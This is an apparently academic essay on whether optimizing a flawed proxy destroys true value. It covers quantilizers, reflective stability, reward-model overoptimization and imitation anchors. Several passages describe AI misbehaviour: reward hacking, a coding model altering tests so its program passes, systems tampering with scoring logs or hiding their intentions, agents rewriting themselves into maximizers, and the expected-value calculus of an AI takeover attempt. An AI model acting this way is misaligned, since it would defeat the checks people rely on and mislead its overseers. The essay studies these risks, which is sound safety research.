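Gillen suggests that if the reference policy describes human behaviour, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is roughly as intelligent as one person in a thousand. He warns against trusting the comparison too far, partly because it ignores how general the ability is. Such a person is very able, but thousands of people have worked on cancer for decades without curing it. Lowering q to one in a million would help less than it might seem. If ability follows a bell curve, the average of those selected rises from 3.4 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the bound on harm becomes a thousand times weaker.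 Cohen and several colleagues have designed a more cautious way of anchoring a system to human behaviour, but they likewise admit that their method gives no roadmap to top performance.

### What many bounded steps could do

The 50 obstacles look much easier to overcome if people can check each step before the next begins. The system can then retry any attempt that fails. It needs two attempts per obstacle on average, or about 100 in total, and none has to be better than ordinary human work.

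Some of Barnett and Gillen's own examples support this reply. People completed the Apollo Program and the Human Genome Project, and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, by dividing up the work, noticing mistakes and starting again. Gillen's comparison with one person in a thousand is about the quality of each plan, not the amount of work. A thousand copies of an able researcher, each working 30 times as fast as a person, would do 30,000 years of research in one year. Not all of it would be useful, because some discoveries have to come before others, as Barnett and Gillen point out.

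The outcome then depends on the checks. Suppose half of all attempts fail, and a check always passes a sound step but sometimes passes a failed one too. The table shows the probability that all 50 accepted steps are sound.

| Share of failed attempts that pass the check | Chance that all 50 accepted steps are sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 8% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Gillen doubts that the checks will be good enough. He grants that when people evaluate research by an AI that may be trying to mislead them, AI tools might make their evaluations 20% more accurate than those of a team trying very hard without the tools. He considers that far too little. If 20% more accurate means that a fifth fewer failures get through, the improvement is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

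This calculation is rather pessimistic, because in most sciences researchers can go back and fix a bad step when later work that relies on it fails. In alignment research, however, some mistakes might show up only once a powerful system acts on them. There is also little time for checking. Barnett and Gillen estimate that an AI that speeds up research thirtyfold does about 97% of the work. If people did nothing but check that work, they would have about 12 days for each year's worth of research. Accepting a smaller speed-up would give them more time, but the lost speed is one of the drawbacks of this approach.

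Developers could also choose a stronger reference policy than one person's behaviour, such as the behaviour of a research group that reviews its own plans, or the output of an earlier restrained system. This can raise ability without lowering q, but only if people check the output before using it as the new reference. Suppose a system picks from the top 10% of plans, and each round's unchecked output becomes the reference for the next, with the same proxy. After three rounds, this is equivalent to picking from the top 0.1% of the original plans, and the harm can be a thousand times the original level.

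So the argument from hard tasks is strong against a restrained system that has to solve the whole problem at once, but weaker against one that works in small steps. How much weaker depends on how well people can judge those steps.

### Whether a restraint would last

A restraint that works today may disappear if the system can rewrite itself or build a successor. A system is reflectively stable if it would keep its restraint in such cases. Reflective stability matters especially for long research projects, which may involve writing software and training new models.

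Armstrong's argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* is about satisficers, systems that stop seeking a higher expected score once it reaches a threshold. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected score, so the expected score is at least as high with a maximizer in charge as with a satisficer. If a complicated plan would reach the threshold, the satisficer could also reach it by turning into a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self, which may be easier for a system that can edit its own code.

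A commenter on the post described a case in which a satisficer can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is not enough. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

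Another commenter objected that a proper satisficer's utility should stop rising at 9, so Sally would have no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. An agent that commits to a whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself either, but in Sally's position it would hold out for the 10, as a maximizer would. The post's title is slightly too strong, because a satisficer whose ordinary plans already reach the threshold has no particular reason to become a maximizer. But it has no reason to avoid becoming one either, so the threshold is an unreliable safeguard.

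Quantilizers have a related problem. The expected score of a random choice is an average of the options' scores, so it can't exceed the score of the best option. A system whose only goal is a high expected score therefore has a reason to stop choosing randomly. Gillen conceded that a quantilizer might build a maximizer. His best guess at a remedy was to penalize plans that gain much more power than people would expect a quantilizer to gain.

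Alex Appel, who writes on LessWrong as Diffractor, found a different answer in *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023). Appel's agent distrusts its proxy. It believes that the true value V differs from the proxy score U by at most ε on average under the reference policy, and it believes nothing else about V. It rates each policy by the lowest expected true value consistent with that belief. In the worst case, all the error lies in the option whose probability the policy has raised most, so the rating is

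E_π[U] − ε · max( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 100 actions with proxy scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and ε is 0.005. Always taking the top action has a rating of 1.00 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.50. Picking at random from the top ten has a rating of 0.955 − 0.005 × 10 = 0.905, and no other policy does better. The agent has no reason to switch from this random choice to always taking the top action, because its own rating would fall by 0.405. The formula is Taylor's guarantee for a quantilizer, but here the agent itself wants to maximize it.

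Appel also shows that the best policy depends on what the agent believes about its errors. If the agent assumes a limit on the average squared error, it should weight options by how far their scores exceed a threshold, a more aggressive form of optimization. If it assumes that the error is small for every option in the reference policy's range, it should maximize over that range. This agrees with the earlier result that a maximizer loses at most 2ε when the proxy is nearly right everywhere. Random choice is worthwhile only when there may be large errors in places nobody has identified.

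Appel proves that an agent acting over many steps can revise its candidate value functions after each observation in a way that leaves it no reason to rewrite itself to pursue something else. Awkwardly, the revision depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. The agent needs to pay less attention in the actual case to a candidate value function that already does well in those other cases.

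So some quantilizing agents can be reflectively stable, at least in theory. But a commenter on Appel's post objected that assuming the proxy's average error is small assumes away most of the difficulty. If the error is small even for plans that build new optimizers, then harmful successors must be very rare under the reference policy, and a plain quantilizer that chooses a whole plan at the start is also stable. If it isn't, Appel's agent may keep choosing randomly and still build something dangerous.

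For example, suppose one plan in 10,000 under the reference policy builds an unrestrained optimizer, and these plans get the highest scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 will then build one 10% of the time. The proportion would be much higher than one in 10,000 if the reference policy describes AI researchers, since building optimizers is their job. The commenter also doubted that developers could show a reference policy is safe by running it, since this would take many runs and some would produce its most dangerous behaviour.

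*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues more generally that a highly capable mind keeps gaining knowledge, which changes it deeply, so none of its properties will last unless something makes them last. Appel's result gives a reason for random choice to last, provided that the agent already distrusts its proxy in the right way. But the result doesn't show how to train a network to have that distrust, and Barnett and Gillen's doubts about training a goal apply to training distrust too.

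### Values that steer the search

Turner rejects an assumption that both sides of this dispute tend to share, that a mind scores outcomes and searches for whatever raises the score. In his account, a value is an influence on decisions in particular situations. Someone who values candy reaches for it when she sees it, plans how to get some when she is hungry, and salivates when she hears the word. A lifetime of reinforcement has given her thousands of these tendencies, and if she lost one, she would still value candy in the ordinary way.

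On this view, she has no internal measure of candy that could be maximized. A search for whatever makes the relevant neurons fire fastest would probably find some bizarre stimulus rather than a life with lots of candy, even though she does care about candy.

Turner illustrates the point with a mother whose son is misbehaving at school. Suppose she makes him care about making plans that she would rate as hard-working. She then has to correctly rate every plan he could think of, because he will look for the one that fools her most. If she makes him care about working hard, she doesn't need perfect ratings. He may still misjudge a plan, but he isn't looking for misjudgements, and if he knows that a line of thought tends to mislead him, he will avoid it.

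A system that valued diamonds could use the same kind of foresight. It could predict that simulating hostile superintelligences might trick it into adopting a worthless plan and so lead to fewer diamonds. It would then work on better ways of making diamonds instead. Its values would not have to be good in every situation either. Turner gives the example of a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a particular holiday home. If he knows this and isn't already there, he will keep away.

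Carlsmith has also questioned whether paperclip maximizers are a good model of slightly wrong values. He imagines an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard such a system would have to optimize before its behaviour differed radically from what people wanted.

Turner argues that a system has a reason to protect its own values from its errors of judgement, but this doesn't show that those values are close enough to human ones. The restaurant agent described by Cross and colleagues could foresee the results of its plans perfectly and still give up customer satisfaction for more meals, because that isn't a mistake by its own standards. Turner answers this kind of worry by saying that a child who likes mocha is not searching for ways to frustrate a parent who likes latte, though he accepts that an AI that cared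 about paperclips and not about people would be fatal. His account of how values work doesn't settle the original question about fragility, which is whether small differences in values are more like the coffee example or the restaurant example.

He also imagines Soares objecting that a system considers more options as it gets smarter, so the search for flaws comes back. Turner replies that a system that cares about diamonds won't want to become smart in a way that makes it delude itself. This reply is plausible for changes whose effects the system can foresee, but less reassuring for changes that impair its judgement in ways it can't detect beforehand.

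### The dispute over quantilizers

Turner and Garrett Baker, another alignment researcher, criticize designs that choose plans by maximizing a grader's score, and they are not convinced that quantilizers solve the problem. They ask where the reference distribution and the threshold would come from, and why the chosen plans should produce many diamonds. Gillen answers that, under his method for setting q, people can evaluate the reference plans, and the proxy's measured reliability determines the threshold. He says the chosen plans will then produce as many diamonds as the system's knowledge of how to measure diamonds allows.

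Gillen also argued at first that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against a grader, and that Turner and Baker had no concrete alternative. After Turner pointed him to later essays that describe one, Gillen withdrew the complaint and guessed that Turner's agent acts a bit like a mild optimizer with more structure inside it. Turner, however, objects to systems whose ultimate aim is a high rating, and he thinks a system can be very good at achieving its goals without having that aim.

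Turner's sketch of such an agent partly supports Gillen's guess. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a generative model to generate five possible changes. It adopts the first change that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until the model produces no improvement. The generative model partly serves as a reference policy, because it produces mostly sensible plans.

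But this procedure can also apply a lot of optimization pressure. If each change were a fresh plan drawn from the model, then after ten improvements the plan would typically rank in the top 1 in 22,000 by predicted diamonds. Real changes would be smaller, and Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out. Most importantly, it doesn't specify how the agent recognizes and avoids a search that would mislead it, the ability his argument relies on.

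His best evidence is that people manage without a perfect measure of what they value. If he chooses between three research projects while in a bad mood, he may pick the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. But people consider few options and have little power to redesign their own minds, so this is weak evidence about a system that can compare billions of plans.

Gillen's argument is much more explicit, but it also leaves an important step unproved. His guarantee needs a bound on the proxy's errors that still holds in use, and it also needs a system that actually chooses at random in the way the formula requires. He expected that a system powerful enough to be useful might have to learn mild optimization through training. If so, its developers could not assume that it had learned the right thing, just as they could not if they were training a system to value diamonds.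 Turner gives good reasons to doubt that every flaw in a learned value is catastrophic, but they are not strong enough to justify leaving out the restraint.

### A world of many powers

Most arguments for fragility imagine a single agent that shapes the whole future. Carlsmith asks whether value would be less fragile if many agents with different values shared power, even if none of them had exactly the values of the person judging the result. Many people feel that it would, but he has not found a very strong argument for this.

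There are two simple arguments that having several agents instead of one would make no difference. Capable agents that can make binding agreements might merge their aims to avoid the costs of conflict, and then behave like one agent with slightly wrong values. Or they might divide the universe between them. If one fills its share with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks, someone who values none of these things gains nothing from the variety. Carlsmith points out that both arguments rely on predictions about how such a world would develop, and those predictions need support of their own.

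Carlsmith has trouble thinking of a convincing example in which rivals prevent strange outcomes by stopping each agent from optimizing to the extreme. The hope is that an agent that can get only 90% of what it wants might never reach the outcomes that perfect success would bring. But he notes that even a lone agent can only choose the best of the options it has.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that agents might respect one another's autonomy and want each agent to run its own part of the future. Values that included this respect would not be fragile, though the respect might not survive further reflection. Carlsmith makes a similar point about niceness. If agent A gives some weight to how things go by B's standards, and A's other aims need few resources, B may do fairly well. In both cases the protection depends on what the agents value, so having many agents is not enough.

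The number of powers may matter more for whether AI systems try to seize control. An AI with slightly different values might find a future run by people nearly worthless, just as people would find its ideal future nearly worthless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0. If it rates a human-run future at 5, it gains on average from any attempt with more than a 5% chance of success. If people can credibly promise it a future it rates at 90, it gains on average only when the chance of success is above 90%. Carlsmith adds that when many AI systems have to cooperate in a takeover, each can expect a smaller share of the gains, which makes the attempt even less attractive.

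He therefore thinks that credible commitments to share power could prevent some conflicts. Such commitments would not restrain a system that was almost certain to succeed in taking over, since it would do so just to gain the remaining 10. But if no system is that strong, they could help keep people able to correct values that turned out to be wrong.

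## What happens to proxy errors under pressure

If value is fragile, as Yudkowsky argues, true value eventually collapses as a system pushes its proxy score higher. Russell expects a slightly wrong value function to leave people only slightly worse off. True value might also level off, which would make further optimization useless but harmless. The outcome depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Researchers have worked out the mathematics for several kinds and measured the effect in language models.

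### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot that optimizes an objective covering only some of what people value. In the model, everything people value competes for the same limited resources.

Their example is a service that recommends videos or articles. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the four values' squares can't exceed 100. The designers leave out diversity and well-being, which are hard to measure, so the service's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero and that the service optimizes revenue and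 engagement quality equally.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

At first the service improves, because revenue and engagement had been neglected. Once all four are equal, every further gain in the proxy score lowers true value. The last 0.14 points of proxy score reduce true value by 1.9 points.

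If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little and put the freed resources into an attribute the objective includes. How much people lose depends on how bad that minimum is. If people valued each attribute by its logarithm, so that having none of it was infinitely bad, the loss in this example would have no limit.

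Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions are met. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for every objective that omits something, whatever method the robot uses to optimize it. These objectives are natural, unlike the spiked functions that Cross and colleagues constructed, so this is a better argument for fragility.

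However, the theorem is about attributes that are missing, not ones with the wrong weight. Suppose the recommendation service had learned an objective that included all four attributes but gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight. Fully optimized, it would achieve a true value of 19.0 out of a possible 20. With a tenth of the proper weight, it would achieve 15.5. So if Grace is right that learned values will be roughly correct about everything, this kind of loss could be fairly small. (Wrong weights are not always so harmless, as the restaurant agent showed.)

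One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard when nobody can list the omitted attributes, and it can rule out most of the benefit. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for anything else, and true value stays at 16.

The other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective, each time naming the attributes that would now do the most good per unit of resources. People can guarantee an improvement at every step if the steps are small and the robot never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible outcome, but the robot must not change the world faster than people can react, and must not interfere with their corrections.

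### Rare and very large errors

In the recommendation example, the proxy's errors are closely tied to true value, because raising the score takes resources away from the things it omits. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also consider errors that have nothing to do with true value, and ask whether a KL penalty can control them. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that

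e^(tx) · P(error > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Suppose the proxy overrates one answer by a million points, and the reference policy gives that answer once in ten million times. A new policy gives it once in 10,000 times and otherwise matches the reference policy. Its average proxy score is about 100 points higher, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly 10⁻⁴ × (ln 1000 − 1), or 0.0006 nats. True value hardly changes unless the answer is extraordinarily good or bad, because the new policy gives it only 0.01% of the time.

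The next table shows the KL divergence needed to add about 100 points in this way under two error distributions. The first is heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x² that an error exceeds x, and the second is light-tailed, with a probability of e⁻ˣ.

| Size of error | How often the new policy makes it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.06 | 99.7 |
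| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 99.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 100.0 |

The KL divergence needed to gain 100 points approaches zero with the heavy tail, as the policy relies on rarer and larger errors. With the light tail it stays near 100 nats, and the minimum for any policy is about 95.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, for any proxy score, however high, and any KL limit, however strict, some policy reaches that score within that limit. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy's true value approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence approaches zero.

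This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a KL penalty, the proxy score and the KL divergence will both grow without limit. We can't use the earlier formula for the best KL-regularized policy to determine which will happen, because its normalizing constant Z is infinite when the tails are heavy.

They are more worried about developers who adjust beta to hold KL divergence at a target. A system can then raise its score with little added KL divergence by making its rare errors larger. Once the score is very high, the system loses little by letting the quality of its other answers fall. Developers could avoid this by making the reward bounded or light-tailed, but that may introduce a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with a clipped reward would ignore the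 largest gains and losses.

When the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, optimizing the proxy increases true value. If true value is unbounded, it grows without limit as developers reduce beta. This is regressional Goodhart, as with the basketball scout.

Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast when they replaced the KL penalty with a rule that accepts only answers above some score, which is roughly what a quantilizer does. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy matches it exactly except for one answer in 10,000, which is of ordinary quality but gets an enormous score. Picking from the top 1% by proxy score gives an average true value of 2.64. The top 0.1% gives 3.06, the top 0.02% gives 1.98, and the top 0.01% gives 0.

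Zero is the reference policy's average true value, so in the end the selection achieves nothing. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since people are no worse off than if nobody had optimized. True value can fall below where it started only if the errors are related to it.

### Light tails are not enough

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling 7B-alpha). They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (units of text), and gave Starling another 16,000 texts written by a language model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the written texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

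They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model would almost never have written it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the language model by about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02 points. These two reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed. The evidence is limited, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the distribution of scores, which is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

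Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also independent of true value, an assumption Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. In their example, true value V again follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds a normally distributed error with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is exact for all other answers.

The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value V, so the proxy looks unbiased. But most very high scores belong to mediocre answers, because only their scores are noisy. Selecting answers that score above 1 gives an average true value of 0.74, while a threshold of 3 gives 0.34. Kwa and colleagues say the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. By my calculation it approaches 1, because the better of the mediocre answers still have an advantage. In either case, true value stops growing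 however high the proxy score goes.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the dependence in reward models is worse than this, because the features that produce large errors also make answers bad. For instance, a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will overrate answers most when they are much too long.

### Gao's curves

This explanation was needed because light tails alone could not explain an earlier result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had found that true reward rises and then falls as a language model is optimized against a reward model.

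"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive. This model's scores were called the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the gold reward along the way.

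If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d).

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form as the reinforcement-learning one also fits DPO and similar methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward.

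Setting the slope to zero puts the peak of each curve at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws, where the gold reward is 1.25. It falls back to the reference policy's level at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws, too many to reach by accident. In general, the gold reward returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reach that point with more training steps.

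Gao and colleagues attribute part of α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

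Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. In effect, the penalty ended the run nearer the reference policy without producing better answers there. This is compatible with the arithmetic experiment, in which a KL penalty kept a model from learning to fool its judge, since stopping early might have done the same. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

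The effect of a given KL divergence also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, yet its gold reward peaked higher. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports part of this comparison. In its experiments, best-of-n was on or near the best reward possible at every KL divergence, and two common reinforcement-learning methods were well below it. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another.

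Collecting new judgements between rounds of training can raise the peak gold reward. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new reward model for each round, the curve predicts an extra gold reward of β·d·ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Retraining in rounds resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, in which people keep updating the objective.

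One of their examples, the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", also shows the limits of using a model in place of people. With 10 draws, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model has its own errors, and the experiment could not measure how far its scores were from what people want.

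### Finding the turning point

If true reward peaks as selection increases, developers would like to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point past which more selection lowers true reward while the proxy score keeps rising.

Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. The expected true value of best-of-n is then

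n/(n+1) · 0.99^(n+1).

This is 0.49 for a single draw, rises to 0.81 for 9 or 10, and falls to 0.36 for 100. The threshold is close to 1 divided by the square root of the worthless share, so making the flaw a hundred times rarer allows only ten times as many draws, or about 100.

With real data, Khalaf and colleagues find the threshold by solving an equation. If V(u) is the average true value of answers with rank u, the best n satisfies

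∫₀¹ V(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

A slight increase in n makes an answer more likely if its rank is above e^(−1/n) and less likely if its rank is below. For n = 100, the answers above this threshold are roughly the top 1%. The total probability they gain equals the total lost by the answers below it.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this balance from a sample of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a stronger and more expensive model. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses randomly among the n draws but favours those with higher proxy scores. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 draws. In another test, with noisy labels, some proxies were so poor that the best setting was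 to ignore them and use the reference policy.

Khalaf and colleagues describe reward hacking as inevitable, but the conclusion of their theorem is only that true reward either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, so it could rise throughout, or fall at first and then recover. Even that conclusion seems to need another condition. Suppose that answers ranked between 0.5 and 0.9 are worth 1, that the top 0.1% are also worth 1, and that all others are worth 0. The expected value of best-of-n then rises from 0.40 with one draw to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.10 with 100, and recovers to almost 1 with 10,000. The riddle about holes follows a similar pattern. The theorem's conclusion does hold if true value rises with rank up to some point and then falls.

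For fragility, the need for true scores is the more serious limitation. An answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times probably won't appear in a sample of a few thousand, so HedgeTune can't account for it. Sriraman and Block's bound on win rate doesn't exclude such an answer either. Developers can use these methods to find where average quality starts to fall, but not to rule out disastrous answers that they haven't sampled.

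### Newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with newer models and asked how far developers can optimize with a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and, at each size, measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 draws.

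The peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derive this from a model in which the true values of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain over the reference policy can be at most

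σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, more optimization can't raise the limit on the gain, and developers need more data to raise it. With twice the data, they can justify only about 0.7 more nats of optimization, or about twice as many draws in best-of-n. In the simplest form of the law, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the peak by only about 40%.

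The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak when the labels had no noise, and about 95% or 96% when they were noisy. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy about equally well, so the slow growth is better supported than the square root. The experiments used no human labels and trained no policies, and the theory assumes a bell curve, which rules out heavy tails.

To show that something close to the bound is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected true value given all the comparisons. Under their model's assumptions, the proxy's expected score always equals the expected true value, so optimizing it can't mislead on average. True value then levels off instead of falling. This suggests that the fall in Gao's curves comes from reward models that give high scores without good evidence, which is a point in favour of reward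 uncertainty if the system's beliefs are sound.

Ordinary reward models still behave less well than this ideal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models using best-of-n with up to 405 draws, a KL divergence of 5 nats. Of the three, the standard model scored its chosen answers highest, but a separate gold model scored those answers lowest.

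Reinforcement learning can produce much larger failures. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning instead of just its final answer. In training with one reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. With a larger one, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

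The researchers then rephrased the first model's answers without changing the reasoning. This removed about 43% of the gain in reward, so that part had come from style. The rest remained, even though almost none of the answers were correct.

### Systems that go after the scoring

Gao and colleagues did not expect their curves to cover systems that deliberately manipulate the proxy. Their models were not capable enough to do this, and the researchers warned that the pattern might break down in more capable ones. Wang and colleagues classify reward hacking by what a system exploits. A system may exploit surface features such as length, fake its reasoning, take advantage of a judge's biases, or interfere with the tests, tools and logs that people use to observe it. If it interferes with those, developers can learn little from the distribution of errors they measured beforehand, because the system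 can change how its work is scored.

Wang and colleagues trace all of these to compression. An evaluator reduces everything people want to a single score, so very different behaviours can score the same. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score alike, and training will favour the fabrication if it is easier to produce. Automatic checks have this weakness too, since a check on the final answer to a maths problem can't distinguish careful reasoning from a lucky guess.

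Training a new reward model for each round may not fix this. Wang and colleagues argue that models and evaluators adapt to each other during training and often end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them. If so, later rounds would add less true reward than Gao's formula predicts.

They also cite evidence that reward hacking can spread from one task to others. A model that learns harmless-looking shortcuts may start to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then deceive people or hide its intentions, even after further safety training. This counts against the hope that capable systems won't try to exploit flaws in how people grade them, although Turner could reply that such a model has not learned the kind of values he describes.

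A limit on KL divergence may do little to stop a model from interfering with its scoring. Suppose a coding model's reference policy alters a test to make its program pass in one task out of 1,000. Doing so in every task would require a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues' longest best-of-n runs reached about 10 nats, so a limit that allows that much ordinary selection would also allow the model to alter a test in every task.

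## Whether a learned anchor holds in new situations

A language model's reference policy is a model trained to predict what people write, although the case for anchoring has so far treated it as human behaviour. If that model makes a disaster more likely than human behaviour would, every guarantee is calculated from the higher probability.

### What a good imitator leaves possible

Suppose the clerk with the angry customer would never delete an account, but a model that imitates him gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. Training hardly corrects this error. A predictive model learns by minimizing KL(clerk ‖ model), which measures how badly it predicts the clerk's actions, and the stray probability adds only −ln 0.999, or 0.001 nats. The anchor instead measures KL(system ‖ model). If the system always deletes the account, this divergence is 6.9 nats, even though KL(system ‖ clerk)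 is infinite.

Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that better training won't remove the stray probability in new situations. An imitator that reasons carefully can't rule out an action just because it has never observed that action. Suppose the clerk's office has never flooded. His record fits the hypothesis that he always behaves normally, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that he behaves normally until the first flood and then deletes every account. More records from dry days can't distinguish between the two. The imitator can only prefer the simpler one, and since the extra clause about floods is short, the strange hypothesis keeps a small share of the probability.

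A system that optimizes a score can use that share. It copies the clerk until the flood, adding no KL divergence, and then does whatever scores highest. "Maximize the score" is also a short instruction, so a careful imitator gives it more probability than it would give an elaborate eccentricity. A similar hypothesis, the double of the true world-model, made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoid new events, but here it lets the system behave in extreme ways while adding little KL divergence.

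### The theorem

The formal version uses an ideal imitator called Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data and gives an n-bit program an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The complexity K of anything is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it.

Let ξ be this imitator, h the history so far, U the score that the system maximizes and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Choose any target v below the highest expected score attainable. Then there is a policy π with an expected score above v and

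KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d bits.

The constant d covers the code needed to search for a high-scoring plan, and the third term tells the search when to stop.

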